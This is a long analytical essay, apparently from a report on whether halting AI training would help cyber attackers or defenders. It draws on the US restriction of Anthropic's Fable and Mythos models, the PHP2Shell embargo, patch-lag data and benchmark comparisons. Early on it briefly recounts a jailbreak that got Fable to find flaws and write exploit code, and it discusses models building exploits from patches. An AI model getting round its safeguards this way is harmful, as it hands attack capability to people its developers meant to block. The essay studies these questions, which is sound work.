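Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China to justify an order that covered foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", according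 to S&P Global (2026).

The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, concluded that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask.

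### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to the government dated 14 June. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. They asked the government to base restrictions on scientific evidence, adopt them democratically, keep them to the minimum necessary and give companies time to correct problems (Defense One, 2026).

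The number of signatories grew from more than 40 on the evening of 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) to nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). A less reliable source, corsummit (2026), gives an undated figure of over 300.

Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter contradicted itself, according to SC Media. The signatories said defenders had lost the best models, but also that these models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They named OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi as alternatives. Schneier, whom corsummit lists as a signatory, had already denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

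Korman's objection is largely right. If other models could do the same work, defenders could have switched to them. The signatories can still argue that the order took away a somewhat better tool and achieved nothing in return, but that would be a much smaller loss than they suggested in the letter.

### What defenders lost

Most defenders had never had access to Mythos, as Korman also pointed out, and they had used Fable for only three days. Fable's filters were so strict that security specialists joked about them. Stamos told Axios that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask it to find every security bug.

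The loss was more serious for organisations that used Mythos 5. Parts of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of its sources said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions, but an editor at The Economist, citing a US official, wrote that the agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, no longer had Mythos.

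The order did not cover the older Mythos Preview, but it is unknown how many of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing kept access to it. That total combines about 50 original partners with about 150 that Anthropic announced on 2 June in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the newcomers still had to meet security requirements. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that several companies told Bloomberg they still had a preview version, but only Cisco and the security company Dragos confirmed it officially. Other participants, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access.

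There is little evidence that the withdrawal harmed security work. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that it would cut short companies' early experiments with Mythos. Neither Bloomberg Government nor Defense One reports a breach or delayed patch caused by it. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws might have shown a drop in discoveries, but Garrity notes that the company did not update it between 22 May and about the start of September.

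To get Fable back online, Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

### What the withdrawal shows about a training halt

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, thought people worried about existential risk might welcome the order as a possible brake on AI development. But the department restricted who could use two finished models and did not tell Anthropic to stop training others. The order may have slowed research indirectly, because Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to both models. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*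 (Axios, 2026) reports that the department exempted these staff from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June. The department kept its controls on Fable 5 until 30 June.

The episode is good evidence that attackers and defenders need the same skill. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that alarmed officials was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic could not block that request for attackers without blocking it for defenders. Stamos and other specialists also told Axios that developers who fear punishment might remove security skills from future models.

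The withdrawal also shows that attackers can easily avoid a restriction on one company by using GPT-5.5 or Kimi instead. It is not evidence about a halt covering every developer. It also does not show that defenders gain more than attackers from extra labour, because nobody measured either side's work during the 18 days.

Timing is the biggest difference between the withdrawal and a training halt. Gloster warned that defenders have a limited period to strengthen their systems before attackers learn to make full use of frontier AI, and that the withdrawal shortened that period. Defenders were losing time while other companies' models kept improving. If every developer observed a training halt, attackers' models would stop improving too. Attackers would still get better at using the models they had, but defenders could use the same period to repair flaws with their own models.

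## The reply that defenders keep advantages that need no new model

Supporters of a halt can accept that attackers and defenders need the same skill and still deny that a halt favours attackers, because defenders also have advantages that no model provides. A company that writes its own software has the source code, receives reports from the machines that run it and usually hears about a flaw before the public does. Lohn lists defenders' control over the design of their systems and their ability to observe their networks among the arguments for a defensive advantage, and defenders would keep both during a training halt.

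Better models might also erode these advantages. A model that reads compiled programs well makes secret source code less valuable, and a model that independently finds an embargoed flaw ends the benefit of the embargo. If so, a halt would help defenders keep these advantages. But source code and crash reports help defenders only when a person or a model studies them, and a better model would learn more from them.

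### Source code

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into machine code for the processor. The compiled file usually lacks the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose, so an outsider who has only that file must work out what each part does. The software's owner can read the source code, look up why somebody changed a line and rebuild the program with extra checks.

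Much of the owner's advantage comes from being able to rebuild the software with sanitizers. A record of recent changes also helps, as it probably did for the finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. With closed-source software, only the owner has that record, so outsiders have to compare successive compiled versions.

Anthropic's test of Mythos on recent patches allows a rough comparison between open and closed code. Mozilla publishes the source code of Firefox, while Microsoft keeps that of Windows private, yet Mythos succeeded almost as often against Windows (38 percent) as against Firefox (44 percent). The samples are small and the two programs differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about the size of the advantage. It does suggest that keeping source code private gives little protection once a patch shows a model where to look. Lacking the source probably hinders attackers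 more when they must search a whole compiled program without that hint.

AI is making compiled programs easier to read. A decompiler translates machine code back into something like source code, but the result is hard to follow. A language model can suggest sensible names and explain what each function does. According to Schneier on Security, studying a program without its source was laborious until tools such as IDA Pro opened the work to many more people, and AI could do the same for finding flaws. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, says that people can now turn even a compiled file into an exploit much faster than before (Barnes, 2026, *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*).

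The gap has not closed, since Trail of Bits still had to build a new system to search the compiled software in medical devices. During a halt, engineers would keep improving decompilers and the tools around existing models, but the models would stop getting better at reading machine code. In this respect, a halt probably helps the owners of closed-source software, as long as their source code is never stolen or leaked.

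The advantage disappears for open-source software, because attackers can download the code of Linux or PHP, read its history and rebuild it with sanitizers, just as the maintainers can. The maintainers know the code better, but a model can help an outsider catch up.

### Telemetry

Telemetry is the data that programs and networks send back about what is happening to them. One crash report may mean little, but a software maker that receives thousands of similar ones can tell that a flaw affects real users. Defenders can also use network logs to spot an attack in progress. Attackers see only the systems they have probed or entered.

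Telemetry can also reveal a zero-day that no defender has found. Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy machines that record what attackers try to do to them. According to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*, MadPot detected attempts to exploit a flaw in Citrix's networking products before the flaw was public. Amazon linked the group behind those attempts to a zero-day in a Cisco product that companies use to control access to their networks. The attackers exposed both flaws by using them, so finding them didn't require a better model.

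The warning came too late for the first victims. CyberScoop reports that the attackers had probably used the flaws to gain long-term access for espionage before Cisco and Citrix patched them in the summer of 2025. These cases also come from one very large company and do not show how many zero-days its decoys missed.

Attackers who use AI may reveal more than they intend. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot captured requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing. CJ Moses explained on Amazon's security blog that the requests included the agents' working memory from the criminals' campaigns. Defenders could keep collecting this kind of evidence throughout a halt.

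However, they need software to interpret it, and some of that software is AI. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, reports that by 2018 up to 94 percent of the malicious programs defenders discovered could change their own code. A defender who only compares files with known samples will miss many of these, so security companies rely on machine-learning models and have to update them as attacks change. A halt limited to more capable general models would allow these updates, but a carelessly drafted one might forbid them.

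Speed also limits these advantages. Withers warns that future AI systems could carry out an entire attack at machine speed, without human involvement. Defenders would then have much less time to act on a suspicious log entry. Better models could speed up the response too, but defenders who let a model shut down systems automatically risk disrupting their own work. Withers expects attackers to tolerate such failures more easily.

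### Embargo, and the PHP leak

In 2026, the PHP Foundation and its partners went through a difficult embargo over two related flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use PHP.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) dates the crucial report to 11 August. It came from Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. The fix changed 390 files, according to *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026).

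The embargo gave PHP's developers 67 days between Calif's report and the first known attempt to use the flaws. Dusch told Barnes that they and their partners used the time to give the fix to distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, help adapt it for versions that PHP no longer supports, and work with firewall companies to give some protection to websites that were slow to update. The Foundation could put several developers on the work only because it pays them full time. A volunteer with a day job would get much less done in that time.

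On 17 October, four days before the patches came out, a MadPot decoy recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned of the flaws, according to the part of its account quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). The developers had to share the details with many organisations, so someone may have leaked them. The attacker may also have found the fault independently, as OpenAI did. Maintainers can reduce the risk of leaks by telling fewer people, though fewer users will then have a patch ready on release day. Maintainers cannot prevent rediscovery. During a halt, attackers could still use existing models to rediscover embargoed flaws, but they would not gain better models.

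The flaws became public on 20 October. According to Daubois, screenshots of an anonymous post spread on social media, and the security company watchTowr confirmed that the flaws were real. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif also published a video of its exploit by mistake. PHP brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

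Even so, the company Chainguard published software containing the fix more than six hours early. Its customers could update sooner, but attackers could study the compiled fix while everybody else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up. Amazon's account partly supports Lorenc, because MadPot had recorded attempts by what seemed to be several attackers from about 02:00 UTC that day. But Amazon could not tell whether any of the attempts would have worked on a real system.

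The leak seems to have done less damage than people feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first mass activity to shortly after the release. The first confirmed success in the reports Tsai collected is an attack on a decoy server, in a report dated 24 October. The next day, researchers at the security company Dream found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers by combining PHP2Shell with a second flaw. None of these accounts confirms a break-in to a real system before the patches came out. The embargo failed in its last few days, after defenders had already gained most of its benefit.

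PHP's developers had wasted a much longer head start. One of them had noticed the first signs of the fault in 2024, while fixing a problem from an earlier audit. The security team suspected that attackers might be able to exploit it but found no practical way to do so, and could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's decision-making and lack of resources. Fixing the fault became the top priority only when Calif and OpenAI showed how dangerous it was.

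This counts against the simplest version of the reply. The developers had early warning of the fault and knew the code better than anyone, yet they did not recognise the danger until outsiders, at least some of them using AI, demonstrated it. A halt would not necessarily have left the fault in place, because the outsiders used models that already existed. The embargo did not produce a complete repair either. In November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, and one of those patches corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

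### Which defenders have these advantages

| Defender | Source code | Telemetry | Embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of widely used closed-source software | Yes, unless somebody steals it | Yes, from customers' machines | Yes |
| Maintainers of an open-source project | No, because attackers have the code too | Usually little | Yes, until a leak or rediscovery |
| Large cloud or security company | For its own software | Yes, from many customers | Sometimes, if the maintainer warns it early |
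| Organisation that only runs other people's software | No | Its own logs | Rarely |

The reply is most convincing for companies that run their own closed-source software as an online service. Outsiders cannot download the compiled program, and the company can install a fix for all its customers at once. A maker of closed-source software that customers install themselves has nearly as strong an advantage, but it must wait for them to update.

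Even these companies may not be able to use their advantages fully. Withers expects the strongest AI to become expensive to run, so defenders might be unable to afford to run it on all their systems, while attackers could still afford to search one part. A halt could ease this problem if existing models became cheaper to run, but attackers would still be free to choose their target.

Most organisations mainly run software that somebody else wrote. They can buy some of the protection they lack. Lohn notes that large technology companies monitor their clients' systems and share information about attacks. But the owner of an ordinary PHP website heard about the flaws on 20 October from screenshots and rumours. The most common advice online was to switch off a setting, but according to Daubois this helped with only one of the two flaws. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds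 of websites offline the next day.

Better models might eventually help these organisations protect themselves. Schneier on Security describes a possible future in which customers find and patch flaws in a vendor's software without waiting for the vendor. A customer's patch might be wrong or break something else, though, and it is unclear who would be liable. For closed-source products, customers would need models that are very good at reading and changing compiled programs. Attackers could use the same ability to overcome the advantage a software maker gets from having the source code. If existing models are not good enough for this, a halt would preserve that advantage but delay a tool customers could use to defend themselves.

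## The reply that patching is the bottleneck

PHP's developers noticed the first signs of PHP2Shell in 2024 but did not release a fix until October 2026. Supporters of a halt can argue that delays like this are the real problem. Defenders already know of more flaws than they can repair, so a model that finds more of them mostly adds to the backlog. On this view, defenders would lose little from a halt and would gain time to reduce the backlog while attackers' models stopped improving.

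Even the companies that sell the models accept much of this. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that progress in software security used to depend on how fast people could find flaws, and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them. Miller (2026) reports in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* that Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, told a conference in August that the backlog of unpatched flaws was larger than ever. On the same panel, Jonathon Ellison of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre blamed years of underinvestment. A training halt would give defenders more time, but not more money or staff.

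### The four steps of patch lag

Before a reported flaw is gone, somebody has to check the report, write a fix, release it and install it.

Checking a report may take only hours, but the report can wait months before anyone starts. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the project, reports that Daniel Stenberg of curl needed hours to check Mythos's first five findings. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step" in its disclosures. By 2 November 2026, about 28,000 of its 37,966 candidates had not been sent to an outside reviewer or directly to a maintainer. Reviewers had assessed 6,376 over the previous year. At that pace, those 28,000 would take more than four years, though many are probably duplicates.

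Anthropic reported in May that fixes for the serious flaws Mythos had found took two weeks on average to write. The true average is probably longer, because most of the flaws had no fix yet and so were left out of the calculation.

The time needed to release a fix varies a lot. An online service can release and install a fix in one step, but few Linux users had the Copy Fail patch even after 28 days. PHP's developers took 71 days from Calif's report to write and release their fix for PHP2Shell.

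For installation, the best data concern flaws on CISA's list of those that attackers are using, which organisations have the most reason to patch. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its 2026 breach report. It found that they had fully repaired only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time from detecting a flaw to patching it fully rose from 32 days to 43. (Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43 days a mean, but Verizon's own text gives a median.)

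Qualys, a security company that supplied data for Verizon's report, gives a much lower figure, a median of nine days from detection to closure (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). The figures probably differ because Qualys counts each occurrence of a flaw separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as closed only once it is fully patched. A company can patch most of its machines in nine days and still need six weeks to reach the last one.

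Abbasi's data also suggest that defenders had not slowed down. They closed more occurrences in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the total linked to CISA's list had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35 percent of its occurrences were still open. About 47 million had no prospect of being closed soon. Qualys promotes its own model of automated repair, so its conclusion that extra staff cannot close the gap deserves some caution. But the growth is evidence for the supporters' reply, and it happened before Mythos existed.

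### What became of Glasswing's reports

Project Glasswing added to the load on the first two steps. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

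It was too early to tell how many of the 530 flaws maintainers would eventually repair, because Anthropic was still near the start of the 90 days it allows for a patch. It had probably missed some patches too, since maintainers do not always announce security fixes and the company has to search for unannounced ones itself. But Anthropic accepted that the low number of patches partly reflected a real problem, because even its slow pace of reporting was adding work for maintainers who already had too much.

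By 2 November, the date of the latest count, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws, or about 12 percent. By May, they had patched 14 percent of the serious ones. The two shares are not directly comparable, and many of the reports in the November count were probably recent, since Anthropic had added more than 4,600 entries to its public ledger in two months. Still, these figures are no evidence that maintainers are catching up.

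VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. According to KIberblick, the counts differ because VulnCheck counted ledger entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic included every reported flaw for which the maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Anthropic's number is therefore the better measure of repairs. Neither count includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products or shows how many users installed the fixes.

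Anthropic has dealt with its shortage of reviewers partly by passing the work to maintainers. By October it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to those who had asked to receive everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Stenberg received 45 reports about curl. Of the 34 that curl published, it judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. It has yet to decide on the other nine. Because there were so many reports of low and medium severity, curl has accepted them only in public since 26 October, in effect giving up the embargo on lesser flaws.

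Better checking before a report goes out seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small AI search and reproduces every finding before it contacts a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and 80 percent of them now have a fix. That is a small sample from a company describing its own work, but GitHub and Microsoft have taken a similar approach. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Other companies have concentrated on repairs. Red Hat's Lightwell project had dealt with 400 open-source flaws by October (Poireault, 2026, *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*).

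Companies can patch flaws much faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool called Claude Security, its business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model that is weaker than Mythos at this work. Anthropic says they were faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. It did not say how serious the flaws were.

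This contrast partly supports the reply from supporters of a halt, since it suggests that organisation holds back open-source repair more than model quality does. But better discovery adds little only where nobody has time to act on it. Mozilla found and fixed over ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. It had developers ready to make the repairs, so the better model led to many more fixes within weeks.

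### How fast attackers move

A maintainer who publishes a patch also shows attackers where the mistake was, because anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one and see which lines changed. If the maintainer has added a check that rejects very long file names, a reader can guess that long names trigger the bug in the old version. Language models have made this kind of analysis much quicker, even for closed-source software. In Anthropic's test on recent Windows and Firefox patches, Mythos turned about four in ten into working exploits.

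So releasing a patch protects the users who install it and exposes those who do not. If better models produced many more fixes but organisations installed them no faster, attackers would have more patches to work from and just as much time to attack before the patches were installed. This is probably the best argument for the supporters' reply, because it applies even if AI becomes excellent at writing fixes.

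Published figures for attackers' speed seem to conflict, mostly because they are measured from different events. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives one figure. Another comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Markovic (2026) summarises in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* (Coker, 2026) gives two more, one from a public dashboard called the Zero Day Clock and one from an analyst at the security company Symantec.

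| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus 7 days, estimated mean for 2025 (Kutscher) | Release of the patch | First known exploitation | Exploited flaws only, including zero-days |
| 1 day, average for 2026, down from a week in 2025 (Zero Day Clock) | Public disclosure | Confirmed exploitation | Exploited flaws only |
| 4 days (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Public disclosure | First attack that Google observed | One flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software |
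| 19 minutes (Symantec's analyst) | Public disclosure | First reported attempt, successful or not | PHP2Shell |

Mandiant's figure, the mean time from a flaw's patch to its exploitation, is the easiest to misread. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that it fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and minus seven in 2025. The mean can be negative only because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists. If attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch and another 16 days after, the mean is minus seven, although the owners of the second system had more than two weeks to patch. Zero-days have long made up much of the sample. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, reports that attackers had used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant analysed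 for 2023 before a patch existed.

Zero-days weaken the claim that patching is the bottleneck. Nobody can install a patch that does not exist, so faster installation would not have stopped the first attacks on those 97 flaws. Defenders could have prevented those attacks only by finding the flaws earlier, and better models speed up that search. Quick patching still limits the damage from a zero-day. At least two groups attacked Microsoft's SharePoint software through a zero-day in 2025, and three more began attacking it after Microsoft released patches.

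N-days now seem to be growing faster. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month to 11. If those averages describe the same set of flaws, attackers exploited roughly 30 n-days in 2025 and roughly 50 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate would then have more than doubled. Google's researchers say it is possible, but no more than that, that attackers are using AI to work from patches and public announcements.

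The same data make the backlog look less alarming. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August, twice as many as in January, yet Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23 percent of those disclosed in 2026. Defenders would be fairly safe with a long queue if they could identify those few in time. But that time can be short. An AI agent working for defenders found the BeyondTrust flaw, and six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of its disclosure.

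Patching also cannot stop attackers who get in without exploiting a software flaw. Mandiant traced 32 percent of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to exploits, more than to any other method. Kutscher writes that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, and that AI was not the direct cause of that year's breaches.

### AI for repair, and temporary shields

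Critics of a halt can answer that AI also helps with repairs. Anthropic reported in June that many of Glasswing's partners were using Mythos to write patches and check new code before releasing it. Checking new code is especially valuable because a flaw that developers catch before release has no patch lag. Anthropic also said it would move its own support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

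deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, makes a similar case for Google. DeSouza, who runs Google's security products, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever once developers build it into their daily work, but describes the transition as a "critical window of risk". For critics, this is a reason not to stop halfway, with models that find flaws well but still need a lot of help to repair them. It is a reasonable worry, although it assumes that the next models would improve repair more than discovery. The figures from open-source projects give little support for that so far.

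Defenders can sometimes block an attack before they install the patch. In November 2026, OpenAI and the networking company Cisco released Shirudo, an open-source tool that puts temporary shields on Linux machines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts from a flaw it has found or somebody has disclosed, and reproduces the exploit. The agent then writes a shield, a small program that runs inside the Linux kernel and blocks the behaviour the exploit needs. It tests whether the shield stops the exploit and whether the service still runs. Once a human operator approves the shield, machines check its digital signature and load it without a restart. Defenders can withdraw it when the real patch arrives.

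Shirudo addresses two of the main causes of slow installation, the need to test a patch and the need to take a system offline. It may help the supporters' case more than the critics', since defenders could keep using it with existing models during a halt. In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's coding tool Codex blocked an attack through a flaw called Java4Shell, but that is weak evidence of how shields would perform on busy commercial systems. A badly written shield could block legitimate customers. A shield that thousands of organisations download might also show attackers where the flaw is, as a patch does.

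Dick O'Brien, the Symantec analyst whom Coker quotes, wants security teams to stop measuring how fast they patch and start measuring how fast they can limit an attack. His advice includes letting only approved programs run and giving each AI agent as few permissions as possible. Organisations can take these precautions before anyone knows of a particular flaw, and without a better model.

### What a better model would speed up

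A better model would probably save the most time in checking reports. Reviewers and maintainers spend much of their effort on false alarms, duplicates and inflated severity ratings, which are partly the model's failures. During a halt, defenders could reduce these problems by testing findings more carefully, as KIberblick and GitHub do, but they would be working around weaknesses that a later model might not have.

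The case is nearly as good for writing fixes. Many of the AI-written patches that Zhang and colleagues studied were wrong though they passed every automatic check. More computing time with the same model may not prevent these mistakes, because they came from misunderstanding the program. If later models made far fewer of them, maintainers could spend less time reading each patch, and a halt would delay that.

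Releasing a patch depends much more on people. A model can adapt a fix for older versions of a program, which was part of the work during PHP's embargo, but it cannot make distributors agree on a release date or keep dozens of organisations from leaking the flaw.

Installation is the step where better models have the least obvious effect. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that the real challenge is making sure patches work and deploying them without causing problems. They are most concerned about critical infrastructure, where staff are scarce and fragile systems have to run continuously. A better model could test a patch on a copy of a water company's control system, but the company would still need to find a safe time to interrupt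 the real one. Some old equipment will never get a patch because its maker no longer supports it.

Human approval also takes time. Verizon's report suggests that there may be a maximum speed, a "speed of light", for any patching process that relies on manual sorting of reports, fixed maintenance periods and formal sign-off. Similar delays affect the response to attacks. In September 2026, AI agents carried out much of an attack on the Dutch Institute of Vulnerability Disclosure. According to Symantec's analysis, defenders detected it after 19 minutes but did not begin to respond for 19 hours. Organisations might drop some approvals if models became reliable enough to act alone, so this limit could also depend partly on further training.

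The queue would keep growing after a halt, at least at first, because existing models would go on finding flaws. Anthropic alone has tens of thousands of candidates that nobody has reviewed. A halt also would not restore the time that defenders used to have after a patch came out. An organisation that needs 43 days to install a fix is already far too slow when a model can build an exploit in six hours, and a later model that needed six minutes would make little difference to it. But a halt could limit how many patches attackers can exploit. Mythos failed on about six in ten of the patches in Anthropic's test, and a later model might succeed on some of those.

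## How much new models add to those already trained

In a halt, defenders would mainly lose the chance to fix flaws that later models could find and existing ones cannot. Nobody can test those models in advance, but comparisons of past generations give some idea of how much they might add. The results depend heavily on whether the models being compared had the same time and money.

### Firefox, searched by successive models

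In the best-known comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then found another 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to the Mozilla post quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). If Anthropic had stopped training after Opus 4.6, Mozilla would apparently have missed all 271.

That is probably an overestimate. VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* reports that the search with Opus 4.6 lasted only two weeks, so a longer search with Mythos would explain part of the increase. The bugs may also have been counted differently. Carlini and colleagues write that they sent Mozilla 112 bugs from Opus 4.6, all of them real, so the 22 must be only those Mozilla considered relevant to security. If Mozilla judged the Mythos findings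 less strictly, the true ratio would be lower.

Anthropic's crash test on open-source software is fairer, because each model had one run at each entry point. Mythos caused a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. The difference in building exploits was far larger. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws, while Mythos produced 181 from the same set.

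These results strengthen the case for a halt. If training had stopped just before Mythos, defenders would have lost about half the crashes in the first test, but attackers would have lost nearly all the exploits in the second. Losing the ability to write exploits would have hurt defenders too. Epoch AI thinks Mythos raises few false alarms partly because it can check a suspected flaw by exploiting it.

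Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was much less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing's credits had just paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

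EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a later model from OpenAI found 81 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla did not know about, so the Mythos search had not found every flaw. Some of the 81 may have been in code written since April, and a second search with Mythos might have found some of the rest.

Other reports give higher totals. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with helping to find the 167 flaws fixed in one release. Totals like this are hard to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla has changed how it counts. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds itself, where it used to group several together.

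### CyberGym and its successor

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems by giving every model the same tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. For each flaw, the model receives the program's code from before the patch and a short description of the flaw, usually including its type and rough location. The model has to write an input that crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one.

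The best systems scored about 20 percent on CyberGym in 2025. A summary of Anthropic's later results gives 51 percent for Opus 4.5, 67 percent for Opus 4.6 and 83 percent for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has since raised the figure for Opus 4.6 to 74 percent, which reduces Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to nine.

The benchmark is now too easy to show the full difference between the best models. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. It also notes that leading models can crash the program in at least 95 percent of tasks if a crash from any flaw counts, not just the one described. More importantly, models are given a description of the flaw they must reproduce, so they don't have to discover it.

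*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) removed the description. Models had to find a flaw in a program, trigger it and write a patch that passed the project's tests, within limits of 90 minutes and $10 per task. In a separate test, the models received a crashing input and only had to write the patch.

| Older and newer model | Found and fixed a flaw | Fixed a flaw they were shown |
|---|---|---|
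| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 19% and 38% | 82% and 84% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.4 | 21% and 66% | 59% and 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 23% and 44% | 78% and 83% |

The comparison is approximate because the newer models took a larger version of the test, with 920 tasks instead of 615. Each company's next model found and fixed about two or three times as many flaws as its predecessor, but two of the three improved only slightly at repair alone. These results don't fit some critics' expectation that the next models will help most with repair. However, the test may understate progress because it accepts any patch that passes the automatic checks. Shi and colleagues found that a few patches stopped the crash without correcting the mistake.

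### The British tests

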